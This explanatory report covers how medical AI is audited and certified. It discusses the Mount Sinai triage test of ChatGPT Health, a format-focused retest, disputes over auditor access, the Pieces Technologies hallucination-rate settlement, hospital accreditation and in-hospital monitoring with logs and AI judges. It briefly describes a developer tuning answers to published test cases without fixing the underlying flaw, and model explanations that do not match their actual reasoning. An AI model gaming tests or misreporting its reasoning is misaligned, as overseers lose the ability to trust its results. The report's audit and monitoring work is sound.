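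The auditors then needed cases with known answers, so they wrote 30 clinical scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. Three physicians independently chose the right triage level for each vignette. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the other half had two adjacent levels that the physicians considered reasonable. All three physicians belonged to the study team and used guidelines that one of them had compiled, so outside doctors might have agreed less.

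Ramaswamy and colleagues then varied four details that should not affect the advice: whether the prompt said the patient was Black or did not mention race, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance or transport made care hard to reach. Combining these details in every possible way gave 16 versions of each vignette, or 960 prompts in total. Each version with a friend's or relative's comment had a counterpart that was identical except for the comment.

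Replies to the same prompt also vary from run to run, so auditors should repeat each prompt. The team opened a new conversation for every prompt so earlier cases couldn't influence later ones, but ran each version only once. A difference between two replies could therefore be due to chance, and only totals across many pairs are informative.

Grading was simple because the prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D. If a system can answer freely, graders have to interpret its replies, and they should do so without knowing which system or version of the patient they are scoring. Auditors should then report results separately for each level of urgency and each group of patients. ChatGPT Health chose the correct level in 66% of responses to the vignettes with a single right answer, but that average does not show where it failed.

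### Errors at both ends of the scale

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

When ChatGPT Health over-triaged minor problems, it mostly recommended an unnecessary appointment, and it sent none of these patients to an emergency department. Its under-triage of emergencies is more worrying, but that finding comes from only two conditions. One was an asthma attack in a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without full relief. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 28 of 32 responses, often pointing out that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis,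 a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it under-triaged in 5 of 16 responses when the prompt included laboratory results and in none when the prompt gave only symptoms.

The team also tested 128 prompts describing stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis or a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health correctly treated all of them as emergencies. Adding them to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions.

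In the published peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a reviewer objected that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if most variations leave its answer unchanged. A standard formula for repeated measurements shows how much this matters:

effective number of responses = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette, and ρ is how strongly responses to the same vignette resemble one another, from 0 to 1. The counts for the four emergency vignettes give a ρ of about 0.6. With n = 64 and m = 16, the 64 responses provide about as much information as six independent ones. The test is therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled this asthma case, but weak evidence about how it handles emergencies in general.

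Among the vignettes with two acceptable levels, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative made a remark, compared with 3.3% when there was no remark. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this anchoring. Nearly all of the shifts with a remark stayed within the acceptable range, and of the 40 shifts with or without one, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the test could not rule one out. Its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

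When the ketoacidosis vignette included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 1 of 8 versions with a white patient and 4 of 8 with a Black patient. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. Anyone with an account could usually confirm a difference of this size with about 25 runs for each group.

### The same patient with and without blood tests

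The clearest result came from a vignette about a 27-year-old man who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and was asking for help. ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only the man's symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt also included normal examination and test results. Normal thyroid and blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer, so the auditors could identify the fault without knowing how the software triggers the banner.

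The team could not establish the cause, because the added material was a block of several results, any of which might have mattered. To check whether medical data in general suppresses the banner, they tested more vignettes describing suicidal patients. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows the reverse of the first case for a patient whose antidepressants had failed. The banner appeared in all 16 responses with test results and only 7 of 16 without them. Across seven scenarios, each in two versions, 10 of the 14 vignettes never triggered the banner, and no simple rule explains when it appeared.

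Auditors can apply the same technique to real records, which, unlike invented cases, include what happened to the patient next. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes a study at UT Southwestern Medical Center that used emergency records from two other hospitals. The researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, but only one of each pair later deteriorated. They then asked AI models whom to see first. When the researchers added one stigmatising detail to the record, the models moved some of the patients who were about to deteriorate down the queue.

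### OpenAI's objection and a retest

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company also said it had built the product for conversations of several turns and was still improving safety before a wider release. The study's prompts did forbid clarifying questions and restrict the chatbot to the information in the message.

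Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They work in Australia, where ChatGPT Health was not available, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one version of each vignette and changed either the wording of the patient's message or the form of the answer.

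| Patient's message | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The free-text format barely affected overall accuracy, but it tripled the measured under-triage of emergencies. Two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters, and every answer they marked as under-triage fell into the 24–48 hour category. Many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The four-letter scale has no option for such conditional advice, which made up 60% of all free-text answers.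 Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but never when it had to choose a letter.

They also had a physician review 24 answers, chosen to include many that the judges found hard. The physician rated 20 of 23 as safe. On 15 contested answers, the physician's preferred advice fell within Mount Sinai's acceptable range only 6 times. Some of the errors counted in the original test therefore reflect disagreement among doctors, especially about the asthma case.

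The retest partly supports OpenAI. The rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the form of the answer, so it cannot be read as the share of real emergencies that a chatbot would miss. ChatGPT Health itself had erred on one of the four emergency vignettes in the versions used for the retest. But free text did not improve the scores, although OpenAI's objection suggests it would, and the asthma case without test results scored badly in every format. The retest also does not bear on the crisis banner, because the auditors counted whether a message appeared and did not have to interpret an answer.

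### Users, follow-up questions and outcomes

Neither test allowed a conversation. Over a third of the free-text answers in the retest included a question for the patient, but no reply was given. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that each model can choose its own questions and every model receives the same information. They consider this the most important experiment still to be done.

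Real patients also describe their cases less clearly than vignettes do, forgetting symptoms and emphasising the wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public under-reported symptoms and misapplied advice even when the model's guidance was correct. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) likewise describes research in which many laypeople could not use a chatbot's medical knowledge effectively. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with real users than with vignettes. That is plausible but untested, and the results might differ because real users can also answer questions or come back when their symptoms get worse.

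The vignettes did not involve real patients, so the test cannot show how much harm the advice would cause. Someone told to see a doctor within two days might wait and die, or might go to hospital that evening anyway. One of the paper's reviewers thought that people in a real emergency would more often call an ambulance than open a chatbot. To measure harm, researchers would have to link conversations to later hospital visits, which only OpenAI or a health system working with it could easily do. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* also lists children's care, medication safety and languages other than English as areas for further work.

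### Using the test in a clinic

The test matters even to clinics that never buy the product, because their patients use it. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. Some will delay a visit because of the answer. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* suggests low-stakes uses, such as translating jargon and preparing questions for an appointment. A receptionist or triage nurse can also ask callers whether a chatbot told them to wait and, if so, assess the symptoms afresh.

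A clinic that installs its own symptom chatbot cannot assume that the error rates Mount Sinai measured apply to it, even if the vendor uses an OpenAI model. The vendor's instructions, the connection to patient records and the rules for involving a nurse can all change the results. The clinic can reuse the method and the cases because Ramaswamy and colleagues published their vignettes and prompts. It should add cases that resemble its own patients, including children and people who write in other languages, and check that urgent cases reach the nurse. A certificate or a vendor's accuracy figure is no substitute for this testing unless it covers the same use and comes with an explanation of how the testers scored the answers.

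### How much access auditors need

Typing questions and reading answers is the weakest form of access to a model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's parameters and activations and retrain it experimentally. They say auditors also need "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

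They argue mainly that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so queries can prove that a failure exists but not rule failures out. ChatGPT Health's perfect score on four textbook emergencies, for example, does not show how it would handle a fifth. The results also depend heavily on how auditors phrase their questions, as the retest later showed. Finally, auditors who see only the final output cannot test components separately. The Mount Sinai team could not tell whether the crisis banner failed because a separate filter missed the danger or because of a fault in the main model, and the two faults need different repairs.

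Casper and colleagues add that models' explanations of their own reasoning often don't match how they reached their answers. This weakens the Mount Sinai paper's claim that the chatbot's explanations showed why it under-triaged asthma.

Fraile Navarro and other colleagues ran the same vignettes through smaller models with public parameters and examined their activations. Activity associated with medical concepts was present while the models read the case, whichever answer format the prompt required, but absent when they chose a letter. This suggests that the multiple-choice format interferes with the answer and not with the reading of the case, which would be very hard to establish from outputs alone.

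Auditors with white-box access could also use the model's internal calculations to search for small changes in wording that turn emergency advice into advice to stay at home. They could test whether a classifier could recover a patient's race from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about political views, in which the model probably isn't responding to the trait if a classifier can't recover it. In medicine, the classifier would often succeed because the record states the patient's race, so the auditors would still have to find out whether the model used it.

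Information about how the model was developed might help clinicians more. In response to the Mount Sinai result, UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* asks whether the model had enough training on uncommon but dangerous conditions. Training records could help answer that. The developer's internal results would show which emergencies it had already tested, so auditors could concentrate on the rest.

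Developers worry that auditors would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors could either run analyses remotely without copying the model's parameters, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. They also warn that a shallow audit can do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence.

An audit must examine a model's outputs because those are what patients receive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it works for any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. Examining a model's parameters might reveal nothing alarming even if the model generates advice that a man with failing lungs should wait until tomorrow. A hospital would also struggle to find anyone who could examine the parameters.

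The two positions conflict less than the titles suggest, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need stronger access, and Casper and colleagues do not propose to stop testing outputs. They disagree about how much confidence to place in a test that finds no failures. The Mount Sinai team found real failures from outside, and needed no further access to justify repairing them. If it had found none, its four emergency vignettes would have been weak evidence that the product was safe. In addition to outside test results, a hospital would probably find it most useful to have the exact model version and the vendor's standing instructions and internal test results.

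### Changes after the audit

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health over three days in January, when it ran on GPT-5-mini. That June, OpenAI said in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. OpenAI's own monitors recorded a 71% fall in flagged factual problems compared with the previous default model, according to Southern's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT on 23 July, a day after a lawsuit sought to block it.

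Independent evidence on the newer model is encouraging but narrow. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health had done worst. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk questions (8%), compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With so few responses, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The questions and scoring also differed from those in the Mount Sinai study, so the difference between that study's 52% and this 8% does not measure improvement, which would require running the original prompts on the current product.

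Even that comparison has a weakness, because the vignettes are now public. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. If the January asthma case now gets the right answer, OpenAI may have improved the model's judgement of asthma or only its answer to that case. But publication also allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to check the original result. Auditors can let others check their results and still detect such narrow corrections by publishing some cases and holding back others of the same type and difficulty. If a new version improves on the published cases but not on the hidden ones, the developer has probably corrected only the published answers. A hospital can do the same with its own chatbot, provided its contract requires the vendor to announce each change of model in time to run the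 cases again.

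## Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies and the certification of hospital AI

Most hospitals could not repeat an audit like Mount Sinai's for every product they buy, so they rely partly on vendors' own figures. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over one such figure (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). Since then, two accreditation bodies have begun to certify the responsible use of AI in healthcare. Their reviewers examine how an organisation manages AI rather than measuring how often a product is wrong.

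### The advertised error rate

Pieces sells software that reads a hospital patient's record and summarises the patient's condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced 5.4 million summaries. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000.

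Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that Pieces had made false and misleading statements about its products' accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that Paxton called the company's advertised error rates "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. The allegation concerned advertising, so the state did not need to show that a summary had harmed anyone. The state did not publish its own error rate, and no court decided whether the advertised rates were false.

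Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, quotes the company as objecting that the agreement "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and deals only with how the company reported hallucination rates. Pieces added that it classified hallucinations by severity and that the industry had no common system for this. The lack of a common system is a reasonable defence for inventing a classification, but it also meant that a hospital that read "severe" in an advertisement could not know what the word covered.

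The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a written promise to the state, and it involved no payment. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its products' output, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also tell customers about training data, intended uses, known limitations and misuses that could endanger patients. Hospitals therefore learn more than before, but the audit is optional, and Pieces would choose and pay the auditor. The settlement also doesn't specify how many summaries anyone must check.

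### How much checking the claim needs

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error. The true rate p may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare error. If every summary has the same chance p of containing a severe error, independently of the others, then the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only one time in twenty:

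(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to samples of different sizes and to the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces's software had written.

| Summaries reviewed, with no severe error found | Upper bound on the true rate | Severe errors in 5.4 million summaries at that rate |
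|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 16,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 54 |

Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 reviewed summaries with no severe errors. If the reviewers find one severe error, they need a total of about 474,000 summaries. A product that only just meets the claim would usually fail the test, since 300,000 of its summaries would contain three severe errors on average. Its true rate would have to be about one in 1.3 million for it to have an 80% chance of producing no severe errors in a sample of that size.

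At three minutes per summary, 300,000 reviews would take 15,000 hours, or seven to eight years of full-time work for one person. Three minutes is a short time to compare a summary with the record of a hospital stay, and the formula holds only if reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, they have to read twice as many summaries. Errors may also cluster, for instance if the software handles one hospital's records poorly, and a sample from a few hospitals would then be less informative than its size suggests. Reviewers would also have to start over after a substantial update to the model.

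An AI judge could screen all 300,000 summaries and pass suspicious ones to clinicians, who would read perhaps a few thousand. Testers could plant severe errors to measure how many the judge misses. If it catches all 300 planted errors, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 1%, which hardly changes the final bound. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, though, and errors that testers invent may be easier to detect than those a language model produces.

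Most hospitals don't need to prove a severe error rate as low as one in 100,000 and can instead calculate the sample size from the rate they could tolerate. For example, finding no severe errors in 3,000 summaries would support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. At 500 summaries a day, that still allows for one severe error every two days, so the hospital's doctors would have good reason to keep checking.

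### What counts as severe

The definition of a severe error can change the reported error rate more than the sample size can. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 1,000 hallucinations, 50 of which could cause serious harm if nobody corrected them, and clinicians catch all but one of those 50. A vendor could report a hallucination rate of 1%, a serious hallucination rate of 0.05%, or a rate of 0.001% for serious hallucinations that escape review. All three would be true, but the last depends partly on the hospital's own staff catching errors.

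The AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, hallucinated in 11.5% of its texts. If Pieces's software did so as often, its advertised rate would be true only if fewer than one in 11,500 of the affected summaries had a severe hallucination. The Davis physicians considered a far larger share of the faulty drafts potentially dangerous. The comparison shows how much Pieces's figure would depend on the definition of "severe". It does not show that the figure was wrong, because the Davis software drafted notes from conversations, while Pieces's summarises records.

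When errors are rare, the result is also sensitive to individual judgements. If reviewers read 300,000 summaries and classify two hallucinations as moderate and none as severe, the upper bound on the rate of severe hallucinations is one in 100,000. If a second group of clinicians considers both severe, the bound rises to 2.1 in 100,000 and the product no longer meets the claim. Reviewers should agree on the definition of "severe" and test it on examples before they start, and someone other than the vendor should settle borderline cases.

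The rate also depends on the unit counted, as it does for AI scribes. One severe hallucination per 100,000 sentences would mean about one per 3,300 summaries of 30 sentences each. A hallucination rate excludes omissions, so a summary that failed to mention a drug allergy would not affect the advertised figure.

### What the Joint Commission and URAC certify

The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, with members that include hospitals and technology companies. That September they published voluntary guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training.

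Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a product and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. Hospitals should also test tools regularly and report errors to the vendor. The guidance sets no sample size or maximum error rate, and it explicitly does not validate the tools. Hospitals may use the vendor's monitoring dashboards. This can save a small hospital much work, but it means the vendor measures its own product.

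The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend more frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions than for those that help with documentation. This distinction is hard to apply to generative AI. Pieces's summaries are documentation, but a doctor who takes over a patient at night may base decisions on them. A hospital that classified such products by their purpose alone would check them too rarely.

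The Joint Commission turned the guidance into a certification in June 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, any healthcare organisation can apply, and the programme does not certify individual products. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it recognises hospitals for their governance, safeguards and monitoring processes. CHAI had released playbooks with practical advice on meeting the standards a few days before the certification launched.

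Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The announcement lists the areas the Joint Commission evaluated, including monitoring and bias reduction, but gives no test results. A patient can learn from it that the network has a process for finding errors, but not how many have been found.

URAC, another private accreditation body, started its programme earlier and accepts both users and developers of AI. *URAC AIHC Accreditation Development and Standards* (Griffin, 2026) presents the programme partly as a response to uncertain and potentially conflicting rules, since 38 states enacted AI measures in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, reviewers examine risk management, business management and performance monitoring. URAC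 gave its first three accreditations in 2026 to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (HIT Consultant, *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks*). It now has eight accredited organisations.

URAC's *Where innovation meets accountability in health care AI* promotes the accreditation as a way for organisations to show that their AI systems are safe, but also states that it "does not certify" an AI system's safety or effectiveness. The second statement is the accurate one, because URAC assesses whether processes and governance meet standards. A developer could have an excellent procedure for recording hallucinations and still sell a product that hallucinates often.

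There is still a good argument for certifying organisations. A hospital with competent staff and a working system for reporting errors can respond when a product changes or suits its patients badly, whereas a certificate for the product might be out of date within weeks. But a reviewer can judge whether a hospital's monitoring works only by looking at what the hospital has measured. For each generative tool, the certifiers could ask how many outputs the hospital reviewed, how it chose them, and how many severe errors it found.

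### The plan for assurance laboratories

CHAI had earlier supported a more ambitious plan to test the products themselves. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published by Shah, Halamka and colleagues in JAMA in January 2024, proposed that laboratories across the country evaluate AI models on data from different populations and share the results. Hospitals without data scientists could then have relied on tests not run by the vendor. Its co-authors included officials from the FDA and the federal office for health information technology.

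The main objection concerned independence. CHAI's members include large academic hospitals and technology companies, many of which develop AI. If they ran the laboratories or wrote the tests, they could influence which of their competitors' products reached the market. Republican members of Congress raised this concern in 2024, and health officials in the Trump administration later rejected the idea of CHAI as a gatekeeper for the industry. The objection has force, but it applies more to who controls the laboratories than to whether the products should be tested. A laboratory could publish its methods and exclude staff with an interest in the product or its rivals.

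Federal policy has since favoured voluntary schemes. Fierce Healthcare reports that the health department is pushing the industry to innovate while forgoing regulation, and suggests that private accreditation could suit this approach. FDA rules for medical devices cover some products, but not most of the documentation software that hospitals buy.

### Money, published results and refusals

Private accreditation bodies depend largely on fees from the organisations they review, which gives them a reason to avoid standards that many paying applicants would fail. Financial auditors work under a similar arrangement, and their findings still have value. Reviewers at the Joint Commission and URAC do not work at the hospitals they review, but those hospitals pay the reviewers' organisations. The assurance laboratories would have faced the same problem if developers had paid for their own tests.

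A reviewer's detailed findings would be more useful to other hospitals than the certificate. The Joint Commission already runs a similar certification for the use of health data. Its *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) describes a review in which the organisation prepares for the visit, the reviewers write a report, and an exit conference follows. The public announcements of AI certifications name the recipients and the areas reviewed, whereas the assurance laboratories were supposed to share their results.

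Either body can refuse to certify an applicant that does not meet its standards, but both programmes are voluntary, so a hospital that fails can keep using the same AI. Announcements name successful applicants, so a patient whose hospital has no certificate cannot tell whether it failed, is still waiting or never applied. Hospitals already share safety problems confidentially under the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, which recommends reporting AI incidents to an independent organisation without naming the hospital. Certifiers could publish refusals and the reasons for them in the same anonymous form without discouraging applicants.

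It is not yet clear whether certification makes care safer. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance lists better patient safety and outcomes among its benefits, but includes no measurements to support either. The first hospital network received the Joint Commission's certificate only in July 2026, so there has been little time to study patients' outcomes. Evidence on ordinary accreditation gives some reason for caution. In a 2018 BMJ study, Lam and colleagues compared accredited American hospitals with hospitals that state agencies inspect. They found that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and was only slightly associated with fewer readmissions.

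A study of AI certification could compare the rate of serious errors in signed notes before and after hospitals earn the certificate, using hospitals still waiting for review as a control. Comparing certified hospitals with all others would overstate the certificate's effect, because the hospitals that apply first probably have more money and expertise.

### How many hospitals test AI themselves

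National evidence on local testing comes mainly from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, and so far it mostly concerns predictive AI. In Health Affairs, Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, reports that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those users, according to MedTech Dive, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy with their own data and 44% for bias.

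Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or had developed their own models. Poorer hospitals more often buy a finished product that may have been trained on a different kind of patient, so local testing is least common at the hospitals that need it most.

Testing became more common the following year. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most models after introducing them. Including hospitals that checked only some or a few models, the 2024 figures were 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring. Another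 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias, so only a few per cent said they did no testing.

In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals that adopted generative AI early already had experience testing predictive models. They counted three practices: evaluating most or all predictive models for accuracy, evaluating them for bias, and monitoring them in use. Among hospitals with all three, 40% already used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. Among those with only one, 61% already used it and 18% planned to.

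The hospitals that tested most thoroughly were therefore not the fastest to adopt. They may have been more cautious, though a similar pattern could appear if a few large hospital chains made the same decision. From Everson and colleagues' figures, about 23% of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI had none of the three practices. Experience with predictive models would not have prepared those hospitals to count hallucinations in a summary.

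Adoption has since moved much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The 2024 survey had counted only tools built into the electronic record, and by that narrower measure use rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The most common use was documenting visits, at 73% of hospitals, and about a third used AI to summarise charts for nurse handovers. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used a third party's product and 29% had developed or adapted their own. If the pattern for predictive models holds, relying on outside products makes hospitals less likely to test them locally.

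Richwine and colleagues did not measure testing. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals separately about their evaluation of generative AI, and also asks for what share of their generative tools they have information on development, testing and intended use. The answers should show how many hospitals test, but provide less information about how well they do it. For predictive AI, hospitals choose from options that include "all models" and "most models". With the same options for generative AI, a hospital that had read 50 summaries from each tool would give the same answer as one that had read 5,000, although finding no severe errors in 50 summaries cannot rule out a rate of one in 20.

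## Monitoring language models inside hospitals

A language model's performance can drift even if nobody at the hospital changes it. Vendor updates and changes in the patients can cause this, and Baydili and colleagues also list new coding systems and changes in the data that other software passes to the model. One doctor is unlikely to notice the drift. If the share of notes with a serious error doubles from 2% to 4%, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day encounters one almost every day instead of every two or three days, and overlooks some of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that clinicians should not be solely responsible for a system when they cannot inspect its training data or detect drift on their own. It assigns local evaluation, monitoring and incident response to the hospital.

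### From the log to the off switch

Monitoring starts with a log of every request, in which the hospital stores the model's input and output, the model version, and what the clinician finally sent or signed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes also recording the standing instructions, the settings that control the length and variety of the output, and who approved each change.

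Ojewale and colleagues use an invented case to illustrate the need for better records. An AI assistant drafts visit notes in primary care, and some months after its launch the patient safety office notices a cluster of patients whose follow-up for abnormal results came late. In many of these cases the doctor had used the assistant. To find out whether it left out recommendations, investigators need to know which version and instructions were active at each visit, and how often doctors accepted the suggested plan almost unchanged. Ojewale and colleagues write that many organisations scatter these details across vendor documents, software settings and email threads. They propose keeping them in one time-stamped record that nobody can alter without being noticed.

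The vendor may not announce every update, so the version in the log can be wrong. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) suggest tracking response time and the amount of text per request, since a sudden change in either may mean the model now behaves differently. A hospital can also send the model the same test cases every week and compare the answers.

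Experts then read a sample of the logged texts. Part of the sample has to be random, because only a random sample shows how common errors are across all notes. The hospital can add notes that are more likely to contain errors, such as very long ones or those from visits with an interpreter, as long as it counts them separately. The experts need the recording or the patient's record to compare with the note, or they will miss most omissions.

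From the reviews, the hospital calculates rates, such as serious errors per 1,000 notes, and plots them over time for each department and patient group. Clinicians' edits and rejections take almost no effort to collect and belong on the same charts, although a fall in edits is ambiguous. Before launch, the hospital also sets an alarm limit for each rate, at which somebody has to act.

When a rate crosses its limit, investigators first check that the rise is real and not the result of, say, a stricter reviewer. They can then rerun the affected inputs, changing one element at a time, such as the model version, the instructions or the documents the software retrieves. Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to keep example inputs from every use of the model for this purpose. Fixing the fault often does not require a new model, and rewording the instructions or correcting a database may be enough.

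Until the model is repaired, the hospital can restrict it to the uses where it still works, go back to an earlier version or switch it off. All of these options require preparation. The vendor has to keep the old version available, which the hospital can require in the contract, and staff have to be able to do the work without the model. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they no longer use, which makes it hard to take a failing model offline, and they recommend regular practice without AI. Someone also needs the authority to order these changes. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the common situation in which nobody has clearly assigned the duty to monitor and correct a clinical AI system.

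Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has a platform for monitoring AI, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS). The name refers to pharmacovigilance, the tracking of a drug's side effects after it reaches the market. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salwei and colleagues designed the platform around performance, process, outcomes, fairness and ways to consult others about a problem. For an AI scribe, a hospital might measure performance by the rate of serious errors, process by the share of drafts that doctors use, and outcomes by the number of missed follow-ups. To check fairness, it could compare these figures between groups of patients. El Arab and colleagues discuss the work as a study of governance and design, so it can suggest what a hospital might display but is weak evidence that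 the platform catches failures in time.

### An AI judge as the first reader

Experts can read only a small share of a hospital's notes, whereas an AI judge can read all of them. The hospital gives the judge the note, the transcript or record it is based on, and written criteria. The judge may grade the whole note or check its statements one by one against the source. Reviewers then read the notes the judge flags.

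Suppose 20 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, and the judge catches 80% of the errors and clears 95% of the sound notes.

| | Notes with a serious error | Sound notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Judge clears | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

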